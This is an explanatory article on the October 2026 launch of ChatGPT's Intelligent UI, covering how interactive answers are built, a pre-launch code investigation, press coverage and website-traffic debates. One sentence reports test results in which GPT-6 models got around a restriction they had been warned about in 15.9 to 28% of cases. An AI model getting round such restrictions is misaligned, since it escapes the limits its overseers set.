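# Press and user reception of ChatGPT's Intelligent UI after its October 2026 launch

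## What OpenAI launched in October 2026 and how an interactive answer is made

Intelligent UI is a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that adds charts, diagrams, forms, buttons, calculators and small games to its answers. "UI" is short for user interface, the part of a program that people see and operate. Someone who asks how to split a restaurant bill may now get a small calculator with fields to fill in, instead of a written-out sum. OpenAI began releasing the feature on 7 October 2026, together with GPT-6, a new generation of the language models behind ChatGPT.

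Intelligent UI is an example of what engineers call generative UI. Lossless Group, in a profile of an open-source project in the same field, defines this as interfaces that a language model produces while the software is running, instead of a developer writing them by hand. ChatGPT already had interactive parts that developers had built in advance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it gained flashcards on 22 September 2026. The user taps a card to flip it, then marks the answer as known or needing more practice. Every set of flashcards works the same way, whatever the subject. A week later OpenAI let plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to outside services, show their own panels and forms, which developers had also prepared in advance. With Intelligent UI, the model chooses and arranges the elements when the question comes in, so two people who ask about mortgages may get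 quite different tools. Before the launch, RuntimeWire had found a system with the internal name GenUI in OpenAI's code.

### Who got the feature, and when

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, a month earlier, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, calling it a "generational leap". Two lighter versions, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September, but only in ChatGPT's Work (an agent mode for tasks with many steps) and Codex (which writes software). The Chat tab, where ordinary conversation takes place, still used the previous generation. In August OpenAI had given Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats and announced GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for Free and Go accounts. Users who said in October that ChatGPT had become better or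 worse were talking about those GPT-5.6 models.

On 7 October, OpenAI brought GPT-6 and Intelligent UI to the Chat tab, starting with the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. These plans got GPT-6 Sol, though availability on Enterprise also depended on an administrator's settings. OpenAI set 8 October as the start for Free and Go, which got GPT-6 Luna. Go is a paid subscription, so some paying users got Luna too. Work and Codex kept their existing models. OpenAI had begun to bring a newer Sol, GPT-6.1, to Work and Codex on 29 September, so a test of "Sol" in Codex is poor evidence about interactive answers in Chat.

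OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the time. *聊天框的终结，OpenAI向12亿用户下放GPT-6* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), explains how the company could afford to open a new generation of models to so many people by pointing to the division between Sol and Luna. Luna is the cheaper model, meant for very large numbers of requests. OpenAI also said that better caching, which reuses input the system has already processed, could cut the cost of such input to a tenth. The division between Sol and Luna also means that a complaint from a free account and praise from a Plus account may concern different models.

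The same article says GPT-6 opened to all 1.2 billion users on 8 October, Beijing time, which treats OpenAI's two stages as one. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* is more carefully worded in its headline, which says free users get the feature "starting today". A rollout does not reach every account on the day it starts, so a free user who noticed no difference on 8 October may not have had the feature yet.

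ChatGPT users can choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Intelligent UI works at every setting from Instant to Extra High, but not with the Pro reasoning option, which uses GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers who select the strongest model in the Chat tab therefore do not get interactive answers. To be useful, a report of a test needs to include the plan and reasoning setting as well as the prompt.

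### From the question to a working interface

ChatGPT first chooses a format, which it can do without instructions from the user. OpenAI says it can "still use a simple text answer when that works best". OpenAI trained its models to make this choice. 杨 (2026) reported in *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the training covered how to lay out information, when an answer needs interaction and when text is enough. The model can still choose badly, for example by building a dashboard for someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg, or by writing six paragraphs for someone comparing five phone contracts.

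If the model responds with an interface, it assembles one from components. A component is a ready-made part, such as a button, slider, chart or form, with its look and basic behaviour already set. The model selects which components to use, their order, and their labels and starting values. OpenAI offers a similar kit of buttons, cards, input controls and basic layout elements to outside developers who build apps for ChatGPT. That kit is not the library behind Intelligent UI, but it gives a fair idea of what such a library contains.

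A model could also write the code for each interface from scratch. This would give it more freedom but also more chances to make mistakes, because it would have to program every button anew. For this reason, OpenUI, an open-source system from Thesys, restricts the model to a fixed set of components. Lossless Group explains that this prevents the model from making up elements that do not exist. However, the interface can then contain only what the components allow. If the library has no component for a seating plan, the model will tend to use a table or a list, even when a seating plan would be more suitable.

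At this stage the model's output is still a description of an interface. A compiler turns it into something that appears on the screen and responds to the user. Compilers normally receive a finished program, but this one has to start before the program is finished, because a language model writes its output one fragment of text, or token, at a time, and the user is already waiting. If the model had only written a slider's label as far as "Number of peo", software that needed complete input would show nothing, or an error, until the rest of the line arrived. OpenAI gave its models components that can appear gradually, and software to process them, so the interface takes shape while the model is still writing.

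OpenUI deals with the same difficulty by using a small language that can still be read when a line breaks off in the middle. On the project's benchmarks, it needs 47 to 67% fewer tokens than equivalent formats based on JSON, a common way of writing structured data. Since a model produces tokens one after another, a shorter description generally reaches the screen sooner and costs less to produce. OpenAI's compiler may well differ in its details, but a company that serves over a billion people a week has good reason to care about speed and cost.

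The launch also changed when users start to see an answer. Reasoning models usually finish thinking before they reply. GPT-6 can start its reply while it is still thinking or using tools such as web search, and add further findings without another message from the user. OpenAI reported that the average wait before GPT-6 Instant began to answer search questions was 44% shorter than with GPT-5.6 Instant. 虎嗅网 described this as a 44% faster search response, but the figure measures the time until an answer begins, not the time until it is complete.

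OpenAI judged the interfaces on clarity, usefulness and completeness. An interface can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a savings calculator with two neat fields is clear, but it is incomplete if it has no field for the interest rate. Correctness is not listed as a separate quality. It should count as part of usefulness, since a calculator with a wrong formula is useless, but someone rating the interface can easily miss a wrong formula when the form looks tidy.

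Some of the shortcomings OpenAI acknowledged at the launch concerned the models more than the interfaces. 杨 reports that, in tests of whether a model respects a warning, GPT-6 Sol got around the restriction in 28% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 15.9%, compared with 34% and 27% for the GPT-5.6 versions. The tests did not measure whether charts are accurate, and OpenAI ran them mostly on low-risk simulated tasks, at the highest reasoning setting and without the product's safeguards.

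### OpenAI's own examples

OpenAI illustrated the feature with everyday subjects. For a Sunday roast, ChatGPT combines the recipe with a cooking timetable. For a road trip, it maps the stops and marks those worth a detour. When asked how a seven-speed bicycle works, it produces a diagram in which users can tap a part to highlight it and see an explanation of what it does. OpenAI also showed tools that people can use inside the conversation: a savings calculator, a bill splitter and a game.

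These examples differ so much in difficulty that success with a recipe is weak evidence that a game will work. For the roast and the road trip, ChatGPT mostly has to arrange facts it could equally have given in prose, such as the cooking time for a joint of beef or the location of a town, and the quality of the answer depends on those facts. The bicycle diagram also needs a correct drawing, with each label attached to the right part. A savings calculator needs a formula that holds for every amount a user might enter. A game is harder still, because its rules must work together through a long series of moves that the model cannot know in advance, and a single faulty rule can make it unplayable.

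OpenAI also chose these demonstrations for its own announcement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on social media that after using the update there was no going back to the old Chat. Chief executives usually praise their new products, so his comment is no substitute for a test by someone outside the company.

The bill splitter is the easiest of the examples to follow through in numbers. What follows is an illustration and not an observed output of ChatGPT. Six friends have a bill of $180 and want to leave a tip of 18%. Each person's share is

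share = bill × (1 + tip rate) ÷ number of people

which gives $180 × 1.18 = $212.40 for the table and $35.40 each. ChatGPT can put that in one line of text, and for this question the line is as good as any interface. Then the friends decide that the one whose birthday it is should not pay. With a text answer, somebody types a second message and waits for the new sum. With an interface, somebody taps the minus sign beside the number of people, and the share changes to $42.48. If they then wonder about a 20% tip, that is another tap or two, where the text version would need a third message.

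So the gain comes from follow-up questions, but only those the interface was built to handle. One of the friends might have had only a salad and want to pay less. If the bill splitter has no field for unequal shares, they have to type a new request. A mistake in an interface also affects more results than a mistake in a sentence. A formula that left out the tip would give $30 each for six people and $36 each for five. Both figures look reasonable at a glance, and every other setting would be wrong in the same way. A text answer that shows its working gives the reader a chance to notice that the tip is missing.

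### Changes between October and December

Most of the tests that reviewers ran in October used GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, and Intelligent UI appears to have stayed the same for several weeks after that. The release notes up to 30 October list no change to it after the launch. On 16 October OpenAI made the Pro model in the Chat tab faster and let it run several agents in parallel, but the Pro option does not support Intelligent UI. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for Work and Codex on 26 October and states that it is not available in Chat. For 10 to 13 November, OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу*, the Ukrainian edition of its product notes, has entries on a shopping wallet, business profiles and the retirement of older voice modes, but none on interactive answers.

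The models behind Chat did change on 23 November, when OpenAI began to roll out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for the Chat tab on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026). OpenAI described it as much better at complex requests, especially when the user gives detailed instructions or wants something looked up online. It also picks out finer details in photographs, such as the text on a label, and focuses comparisons on what the user cares about most, such as price or location.

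OpenAI did not present any of this as a change to Intelligent UI, but some of it probably carries over. A model that follows detailed instructions more closely should build a tool closer to the one the user described, and OpenAI advertised side-by-side comparisons as one of the feature's formats in October. Generated games and calculators might have improved a great deal or hardly at all, and only repeating the October prompts on the new model would show how much. Until someone does that, a failure from October on a paid account is evidence about GPT-6 Sol in its first weeks, and a weaker guide to what a subscriber would see in December.

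The November rollout did not include Free and Go accounts, so an October test of GPT-6 Luna may be closer to the current product than a test of GPT-6 Sol from the same week.

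## What RuntimeWire found in OpenAI's code before the launch

On 26 August 2026, six weeks before the launch, the technology outlet RuntimeWire published an investigation by Ryan Merket into the code of OpenAI's Codex desktop app for Windows. Merket took the app apart and found parts of a system, called GenUI in the code, for placing interactive interfaces inside conversations. The app also contained a large catalogue of ready-made teaching modules called Learning Blocks. Because Merket read code and did not try a finished feature, the investigation is evidence of what OpenAI was building in August, but not of how good the result was.

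OpenAI's merger of its desktop programs on 9 July probably explains why lessons on physics and cooking appeared in a tool for programmers. The new ChatGPT desktop app combined Chat, Work and Codex, and existing Codex app users received it as an ordinary update. A package with the Codex name could therefore include code for everyday conversations in Chat.

### How Merket examined the app

Users download a desktop app as a package, a single file that contains many others. Merket unpacked OpenAI's package without altering the files. The package carried OpenAI's digital signature, which lets a computer check that the files came from the company and haven't been changed since. This rules out the simplest objection, that somebody had tampered with the app or invented the code.

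Merket then searched the code for named functions. A function is a piece of code that does one job, and programmers usually name it after that job. Before a release, developers often run their code through software that shortens many of these names to a letter or two, which makes the code hard to read. But names that two programs use to communicate have to stay unchanged. If OpenAI's server labels a message "genui", the app on the user's computer has to check for that exact word.

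The last step was to count the entries in the catalogue. This doesn't require a source inside OpenAI, and anyone with the same version of the app can repeat it. OpenAI updates its apps often, so a package from September could give different totals.

### GenUI and the Learning Blocks

The main find was a message type for interfaces, called genui. The ChatGPT app exchanges messages with OpenAI's servers, and each message's type determines what the app does with the contents. For example, the app shows ordinary text as a paragraph. A separate type for interfaces means that OpenAI's programmers had prepared a standard way to send them in a conversation.

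Merket also found a command to refresh a widget, a small interactive panel, after the server has delivered it. This would be useful for information that can go out of date within minutes, such as restaurant availability. On 10 August, OpenAI had begun to show available reservation times from OpenTable, Resy and Yelp directly in ChatGPT's answers. Without a refresh, a user could tap on a time that is no longer available. OpenAI has not said that its restaurant search uses GenUI.

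The catalogue of Learning Blocks contained 442 manifests, small files that each describe a piece of software so that other software can find and load it. The manifests covered 467 combinations of type and version, so some must cover more than one. Their subjects ranged from physics and finance to cooking and CPR.

RuntimeWire defends its count of 467 on the grounds that each combination is a distinct entry that the app can identify. The app also held 901 visualization files, but that figure is a much less meaningful guide to how many new tools OpenAI was preparing, because one interactive diagram may need separate files for its drawing, controls and calculation, and several diagrams may share a file. If all 901 files belonged to the catalogue, there would be just under two for each combination.

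Even 467 is probably higher than the number of different lessons, because two versions of one lesson count twice. Tech Dev Notes, a site that logs the switches in the code of ChatGPT's web version, recorded the removal of several on 15 June, including switches for versions 4, 7 and 8 of a "pronunciation block" and one for an audio fix to version 4 (*Language learning blocks*, 2026). A catalogue that listed all three versions would count them as three, though a learner would see only one kind of exercise.

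### The choice between server and app

Merket also found fallback codes for cases where the app cannot show a Learning Block as intended. These codes suggest that the server picks the block and the app only displays it.

Suppose someone asks how compound interest works. On this reading, the server selects a ready-made lesson and sends the app the block's type and version. The app looks for that combination in its catalogue, loads the files and puts the lesson into the conversation. If the user has not updated the app for a month, the server may request a version that is not in the catalogue, and the app needs a fallback. An app that chose only from its own catalogue would rarely have this problem.

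This is a reasonable inference, but fallback codes can also be used when a block is in the catalogue and fails to load, for example because a file is damaged. It is also hard to tell from the codes how the server chooses a block. The language model might pick it, or a separate program might match the question against a list of topics. A model can use the whole conversation and might notice that the person asking about interest wants to pay off a credit card, while simple topic matching would offer the same savings lesson to everybody who typed "compound interest".

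The division between server and app also limits what anyone can learn by examining the app. The rules for choosing a block, the instructions to the model and any checks on the result would all be on OpenAI's servers, which Merket could not inspect.

### What users could already see

OpenAI already had a public preview of a feature called Visualize, so finding code for drawing visuals in the app was no sign of an unannounced product. GenUI had a broader purpose, to deliver interfaces inside a conversation, and a system like that could carry the output of Visualize as well as a Learning Block. That does not establish that the two shared any code, or that GenUI was going to replace Visualize.

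Ready-made lessons had also been public since March, when OpenAI's *New ways to learn math and science in ChatGPT* (2026) announced interactive modules on more than 70 topics for users on every plan. Someone who asked about the Pythagorean theorem could get an explanation and a module that let them change the lengths of the sides and see the result. Other topics included Hooke's law (how far a spring stretches under a given force), Ohm's law, the volume of a cone and compound interest. OpenAI said it planned to add more subjects.

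These modules look like forerunners of the Learning Blocks, although OpenAI did not use that name for them. Both are ready-made teaching material, and both cover physics and finance. If each of the 70 topics corresponded to one entry in Merket's catalogue, they would account for about 15% of the 467. The rest could be later versions, lessons added since March, or lessons OpenAI had not released. The catalogue therefore probably mixed old and new material, so its size is a poor measure of how much OpenAI was about to launch.

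On 8 June ChatGPT began to include interactive bar, line, pie and scatter charts in some answers, at the user's request or automatically when a chart seemed useful. Quizzes inside the conversation followed on 14 August. The entry in OpenAI's release notes closest to Intelligent UI is dated 21 August, five days before Merket's article. According to that entry, interactive content on the web could now start to appear "while it is still being created".

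The August entry suggests that ChatGPT was already generating some interactive content for individual conversations several weeks before GPT-6 reached the Chat tab. A finished lesson from a catalogue may take a moment to load, but it doesn't have to be created while the user waits. The entry also describes in one sentence what OpenAI's compiler would do for Intelligent UI in October. Because OpenAI published the entry in its release notes, it is better evidence on this point than the code in the app.

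### How far the evidence goes

The genui message type shows that programmers at OpenAI had built something under that name, but not whether the system was on, for whom, or whether it worked well. Software companies often ship code long before anyone can use it and switch it on later from their servers, perhaps for a few users at first. They also leave code in place after abandoning the project it was for.

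RESONEO studies ChatGPT in a similar way, tracking its configuration data for search marketing purposes. It attaches a warning to its lists: "Nothing here proves a feature will ship, or when." It explains that a new entry shows only that a name has appeared for the first time, and a missing one means only that OpenAI has probably removed something.

The log's entries on pronunciation blocks, for example, showed that OpenAI was working on pronunciation but were almost useless for predicting what would happen next. Tech Dev Notes interpreted the removal of the switches on 15 June as the end of the earlier experiments, and someone following the log might have concluded that OpenAI had lost interest in the subject. Three days later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could help with pronunciation in more than 60 languages, with both text and audio. The new feature may have grown out of those experiments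 or replaced them, but the log doesn't show which.

OpenAI had not replied to RuntimeWire by publication, so the August article doesn't include the company's explanation of what GenUI was for. RuntimeWire reproduced its own results. Repeating a count catches slips such as counting an entry twice, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of what the entries are, because the same people will probably make the same assumption again. Someone else would have to unpack the same version of the app and arrive at 467 without following RuntimeWire's reading of the files to check for that kind of mistake.

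Tech Dev Notes' *chatgpt.com flag changelog (20260623)* (2026) gives some independent support for Merket's narrower finding that OpenAI's programmers were building teaching material in blocks and numbering the versions. It records that on 23 June, two months before Merket's article, a switch for version 2 of a "language learning block" appeared in ChatGPT's web code and the switch for version 1 disappeared. But the entry concerns the website instead of the Windows app and does not mention GenUI or a catalogue of 467 combinations, and Tech Dev Notes marked none of the changes in it as live.

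The app very likely contained a genui message type and a large catalogue of Learning Blocks, since the files were OpenAI's own and anyone could have checked them. The total of 467 is probably right for that version of the app. RuntimeWire's account that the server chose what to show and the app displayed it is plausible, and it fits the way the March modules appeared when someone asked about one of the topics. Any claim about what OpenAI would launch, and when, would have been a guess.

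### Whether GenUI became Intelligent UI

RuntimeWire did not treat its August article as a successful prediction of Intelligent UI, which OpenAI announced on 7 October. Its October article said that the earlier investigation had not established the name Intelligent UI, a link to GPT-6, or the rollout. This accurately described its evidence, as OpenAI had not yet released any version of GPT-6 in August.

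RuntimeWire was broadly right about the direction. It described interfaces that appear inside the conversation as part of an answer, and OpenAI launched a product that does this. The catalogue also covered cooking and finance, and OpenAI's October demonstrations included a Sunday roast and a savings calculator. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because food and money are obvious subjects for a demonstration to the general public.

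A bigger difficulty is that the two accounts describe different ways of making an interface. Each Learning Block is a module that OpenAI built in advance, and the system only has to pick the right one. OpenAI says that in Intelligent UI, the model assembles a new interface from smaller components. The catalogue Merket found does not show that OpenAI's models could do this.

ChatGPT's flashcards combine the two methods. The cards always work the same way, but the model writes the questions and answers, and OpenAI says the model can take them from notes the user uploads. A Learning Block on compound interest might be similar, with a fixed graph and formula but starting amounts from the user's question.

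OpenAI may also have kept Learning Blocks inside the new feature. If the model can place a slider in an answer, it could in principle insert a whole lesson as one large component. ChatGPT would then use a tested module for the Pythagorean theorem and build something new for a bill with seven diners and two vouchers. Alternatively, OpenAI may have kept the blocks as a separate system alongside Intelligent UI, or dropped most of them once GPT-6 could build similar lessons by itself. The August code is compatible with all of these possibilities because it predates the launch.

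The main difference for users is the kind of mistake they are likely to see. OpenAI can have an expert check a ready-made block before anyone sees it, and a correct formula then stays correct for everyone who opens that version. This matters a great deal for subjects like CPR, where a wrong number of chest compressions could do serious harm. But the block answers only the question its developers had in mind. A lesson on adult CPR, for example, is wrong for a parent who asks about a baby. An interface that the model builds on the spot can fit the question much more closely, but no expert has checked it before it appears.

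It also affects how much a good result proves. If ChatGPT gives a reviewer an excellent diagram of Ohm's law, a developer may have built it months earlier, in which case it would be little evidence of how well GPT-6 designs interfaces. An unusual request is a better test. A reviewer could ask for an explanation of the Pythagorean theorem, and then for the same explanation with a ladder against a wall, a control for the distance from the wall and a running total of the ladder's cost at a price per metre. Anyone is unlikely to have prepared a block for that. If the second interface works and the first is identical every time, ChatGPT is probably using both methods. Identical results don't prove that the first was prepared in advance, though, because a model may also arrange the same components in the same way whenever it gets the same question.

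## News reports and commentary after the launch

News sites began reporting on Intelligent UI within hours of its launch on 7 October 2026, when few people outside OpenAI could have used it for long. OpenAI held a media briefing that day, so reporters had demonstrations to describe. Commentators soon predicted that the feature would take business from software companies, keep people inside ChatGPT and draw visitors away from websites. Only the prediction about websites was checked against much data, and the first figures were misleading because ChatGPT had stopped labelling its links.

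### The first reports

The business technology site SiliconANGLE based its story on the briefing. In *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, Wheatley (2026) describes OpenAI's bicycle and lamb roast demonstrations. The roast dinner came with a picture of every dish and a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests. The praise in the headline is therefore based on examples that OpenAI had picked.

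The lamb roast would make a good test for a reviewer, because cooking time doesn't increase in proportion to the number of guests as the ingredients do. Wheatley mentions only the amounts. A joint of twice the weight doesn't need twice as long in the oven, and two small joints may need little more time than one. If a recipe changed the amounts but not the timetable, it would look complete, but dinner would be late.

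Wheatley also reports from the briefing that users can ask for a more interactive version of any answer, and ChatGPT will reformat it. A later test that stops at a plain-text answer therefore shows which format the model chose, but not whether it can build an interactive tool when asked.

Wheatley's report is less reliable on how OpenAI trained the models. Wheatley writes that they were "pretrained" on the library of components, but pretraining usually means the first and longest stage of training, on enormous amounts of general text. In its announcement, OpenAI says it trained the models to choose a format and use its components, but doesn't say it did this during pretraining, so Wheatley probably used the word loosely.

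Aarush Selvan, an OpenAI product manager, told reporters that the company wanted to make complex topics easier to learn, and that for everyday tasks such as planning a trip "the most helpful answers aren't just text". Wheatley adds that the feature might also widen ChatGPT's appeal, but notes that Selvan did not say so directly. Wheatley is less impressed by the idea's novelty, finding Intelligent UI reminiscent of the "Generative Interface" that Google introduced with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, though more colourful and heavier on graphics. Comparing demonstrations reveals less than using both products for a week would, but the reminder of Google's earlier feature was useful because some headlines that week treated the idea as new.

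In Engadget, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) leads with who would get GPT-6 and mentions the more visual answers second. Amanda Caswell's launch story for Tom's Guide puts the interactive answers first, along with the news that free users would get them. It begins with the familiar annoyance of reading a useful explanation, working out which parts apply to you, and then having to ask another question.

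Caswell's and Wheatley's stories both contrast the feature with a "wall of text", a complaint Wheatley attributes to OpenAI. The phrase is common enough that the two writers could have chosen it independently, but it was also a convenient way for a company launching a replacement to describe its old product. Long, shapeless answers can be a fault of the writing as much as of the format, and a shorter text answer would also fix the problem.

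Engadget and Tom's Guide both filed their stories as news, not reviews, though Tom's Guide later published its own tests. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who try to get websites noticed in search results, published before either. *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* (Southern, 2026) appeared on the evening of 7 October, before free accounts had the feature. The story's summary emphasizes visuals and interactive tools. The journal's readers had a particular reason to care about the tools because many of them run sites that offer calculators and comparison tables to attract visitors.

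Chinese outlets differed from one another at least as much as they differed from American ones. Huxiu's headline translates as "The end of the chat box", while DoNews announced an upgrade to the way people interact with ChatGPT. The DoNews description is less dramatic and more accurate, because people still type a question into a box and the answer still appears in the conversation.

### The threat to software companies

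New Zhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese outlet that covers AI, and the American investment site 24/7 Wall St. both presented Intelligent UI as a threat to software companies. OpenAI had encouraged this sort of thinking. In *OpenAI Just Turned AI Answers Into Tools*, an essay in the newsletter Product with Attitude, Karo (2026) quotes the company's description of its direction: "Instead of people adapting to software, software will adapt to people."

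The argument is easy to follow for small programs that do one job. Suppose someone wants to know how much sooner they would pay off a mortgage by adding $100 a month. Until now they would probably have searched for a calculator, closed a cookie notice, and checked whether it had a field for extra payments. If ChatGPT can build the right calculator in a few seconds, with their loan details already filled in, they have little reason to search for one. The calculator site then loses an ad view or a chance to sell a mortgage.

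The argument is much harder to extend to programs that people use together or over a long time. Four flatmates who share household costs need to enter purchases from their own phones, see what the others have entered and settle up at the end of the year. The calculation is easy, but they rely on a shared record that nobody changes by accident. With a payroll program, somebody also has to keep the tax rates up to date and answer for mistakes. OpenAI described tools that people use within a conversation, not apps that they can publish elsewhere, and a calculator in one flatmate's chat is of little use to the other three.

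OpenAI could add storage and sharing later, which would make the threat more serious. But anybody who wanted to make a lasting program with OpenAI's models could already do so in Codex, which had GPT-6 models two weeks before the Chat tab did. Codex was the more worrying product for a company that sells accounting software. Intelligent UI reaches far more people, most of whom would never set out to make a program, and it makes small tools for them even when they haven't asked for software. That points to trouble for the makers of simple calculators, converters and quizzes well before any trouble for the wider software industry.

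OpenAI was also inviting software companies to offer their services in ChatGPT. Plugins could already show their own forms there, so a travel company could include its booking form, for example. ChatGPT may become a new place for such companies to find customers, although OpenAI would set the terms.

Evidence for the prediction would have to come from the small toolmakers, such as a fall in installations or subscriptions after October that did not also affect similar products without a ChatGPT equivalent. No such figures seem to have been published by early December. Share prices would be a poor substitute because large software companies mostly sell products that Intelligent UI does not imitate, and investors were reacting to much other AI news in the same weeks.

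### Whether the feature keeps people in ChatGPT

RuntimeWire, which had found GenUI in OpenAI's code during an August investigation, argued in October that OpenAI's control of the interfaces keeps users inside ChatGPT. The interfaces work only within a conversation, which makes them a weaker rival to ordinary software but supports this argument. Someone who wants to reuse a savings calculator, for example, has to return to the conversation that contains it.

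Intelligent UI probably lengthens visits, since somebody who would have left for a calculator site now stays to move a slider. It may not make ChatGPT harder to give up, because Google offers generated interfaces too, as Wheatley points out, and a person who switches to Gemini can ask for another savings calculator and have it almost at once. They would lose something only if the tool had taken a long time to get right or had collected information, as with a training plan adjusted every week for three months. OpenAI's own demonstrations were nearly all of things people use once, such as a tool for a dinner for eight.

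OpenAI also has a commercial reason to let people leave ChatGPT. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, reported in August that visits from ChatGPT to other websites had risen 157% overnight on 7 May, to more than two and a half times the previous level, and had stayed there. Pachal argues that OpenAI was building an advertising business on those clicks. Such a business earns money when people click through to an advertiser, so keeping everyone inside ChatGPT would hurt it.

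That is less comforting for newspapers and other publishers. Brand homepages gained most from the surge, and Pachal complains that publishers supply the credibility that makes ChatGPT's recommendations worth clicking. OpenAI could easily send readers to a shop selling running shoes while keeping them away from the article that reviewed the shoes. RuntimeWire would then be right about publishers but not about advertisers.

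### The publishers' argument

Karo, who wanted to use the feature but feared it as a writer, described the worry about publishers on 9 October. Karo had not found anyone else making the same argument and invited readers to look for flaws in it.

Publishers already lose some visits when people ask a chatbot instead of searching, and others when a search engine shows an AI-written summary above its results. Karo adds a new category, "interface displacement", in which the answer contains a working tool, and the reader changes the inputs, looks at the result and leaves without needing the source.

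In the essay's main hypothetical example, a writer on Substack, a newsletter platform, asks ChatGPT how many paid subscribers other writers gain in a month. ChatGPT finds several writers who have published their numbers. In a text answer it might link to each of them, and some readers would click. With Intelligent UI it might put the numbers in a chart, and if the chart had no links, readers would never learn who supplied them. Karo accepts that a chart can include links, but thinks the bigger danger is that readers would have no reason to click them.

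Karo cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults' Google searches in March 2025. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Only 1% of the visits with a summary led to a click on a link inside it. Karo warns that this is a correlation and doesn't directly concern Intelligent UI. The summaries may not be the reason people clicked less, because Google doesn't add them at random. If they appear more often for simple questions, such as the boiling point of water, people would click less on those pages with or without a summary.

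The argument may use the wrong comparison. ChatGPT's text answers already let people avoid visiting the source. A Substack writer who reads "most report between 5 and 20 a month" has an answer without seeing a chart. Intelligent UI is responsible only for the additional visits lost when readers who would have clicked a link in a text answer don't click because they get a chart. For a question that needs only a few numbers, that group may be very small.

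The argument is much stronger for sites that people visit to use a tool. A paragraph about mortgages couldn't fully replace a mortgage calculator, because the reader couldn't change the interest rate and see how the payments changed. An interactive answer lets them do that. Publishers that run calculators, quizzes and comparison tables therefore probably have the most to fear, while text summaries had already done most of the damage to newspapers with original reporting. An interface could also send a few more readers to some sites. For example, someone planning a route on a map might find a link at each stop to the restaurant or museum there, just when the link is useful.

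### The fall in ChatGPT traffic in October

*ChatGPT Traffic Drop Appears To Be A Tracking Problem* (Southern, 2026) reported on 15 October that visits attributed to ChatGPT had fallen sharply that month in several sets of analytics data. The analysts who looked into the drop blamed it on link tracking, though for a few days it had seemed to confirm the fears about websites.

A website can usually tell where a visitor came from in two ways. The link may carry a tag called a UTM parameter, and ChatGPT had been adding one with its own name to its links. The browser may also pass on the address of the previous page, called the referrer. *OpenAI Removes UTM Parameters From ChatGPT Results* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the tags seemed to disappear with the release of GPT-6. Cedric Huesler of Adobe found that the links were now also set to withhold the referrer. Analytics software counts visitors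 with neither a tag nor a referrer as "direct" traffic, along with people who typed in the address.

This explanation can be checked against the number of direct visits. If the visits had only lost their labels, direct visits would rise by about as much as ChatGPT visits fell, whereas they would stay the same if people had stopped clicking.

Huesler compared 9 to 13 October with the week before on about 500 pages that had been getting at least 5% of their visits from ChatGPT. Recorded visits from ChatGPT fell by 31,000 a day, while direct visits to the same pages rose by 26,000, enough to account for about 84% of the loss. Visits from search engines fell by 7%, the same as elsewhere, so the period was quieter generally. This may be partly because it included a weekend and a public holiday in the United States.

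The remaining 5,000 visits a day could be real losses, but the general dip might explain many of them. If Huesler chose the pages for their heavy ChatGPT traffic before the launch, that traffic would also tend to fall a little from one week to the next.

Huesler made two further comparisons to rule out a coincidence. Direct visits rose on two-thirds of the pages that had lost ChatGPT traffic, whereas in the week before, a rise had been about as likely as a fall. Search visits rose on only 45% of those pages, so the pages hadn't simply become more popular.

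The other comparison used consent banners, the notices about cookies that sites mainly show to new visitors. Among direct visitors on mobile phones, the share who saw one rose from 36% to 44%. Among visitors from ChatGPT it was 55%. A rough calculation shows what this would mean. If the old direct visitors still saw the banner 36% of the time and the unlabelled arrivals from ChatGPT saw it 55% of the time, then the share *x* of direct visitors who really came from ChatGPT follows from

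36 × (1 − *x*) + 55 × *x* = 44

which gives *x* ≈ 0.42. Roughly four in ten direct visitors on mobile would have come from ChatGPT. That is a lot, though perhaps not surprising on pages picked for their dependence on it. The exact share matters less than the direction: the newcomers in the direct category were more like ChatGPT's visitors than like people who already knew the site.

A post by Sébastien Billard, which Schwartz quotes, fits the explanation less well. Since 9 October, Billard had seen a sharp drop both in human visitors from ChatGPT and in visits from ChatGPT-User, the program OpenAI uses to fetch a page when someone's question calls for it. A missing tag can't hide that program, because its requests include its name. From 7 October, Billard also saw more visits from OpenAI's search crawler, which collects pages in advance. Perhaps GPT-6 answered more questions from pages OpenAI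 had already collected and fetched fewer on the spot. That would reduce ChatGPT-User's visits even if people clicked on links as often as before. Billard gave no numbers and still planned to look into the missing tags.

Schwartz wasn't sure whether OpenAI had removed the tags on purpose. Two days later, *ChatGPT-Traffic* (Dobler, 2026), an article on the German web design site Dr. Web, called the removal an error that had caused a week of visits to be counted as direct. A comparison of a site's ChatGPT traffic before and after the launch needs to exclude that week or add the unusual rise in direct visits back in. Otherwise, traffic appears to collapse on almost the exact date when OpenAI introduced interactive answers, which makes it easy to blame the launch for the drop.

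Most of the apparent loss in Huesler's data was therefore probably mislabelled traffic. This removes what looked like early support for Karo's prediction, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Five days at the start of a rollout are too few to show a change in reading habits, and the data don't separate answers with an interface from answers in plain text. OpenAI could use its own records to compare clicks on links in both kinds of answer to similar questions.

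### Websites in November

By November there was still no sign of a general collapse in visits from AI services. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) covers an updated report on AI use, which found that AI referrals to websites had grown but remained a small share of all traffic. This counts against the most alarming version of the prediction, that chatbots would stop sending people to websites.

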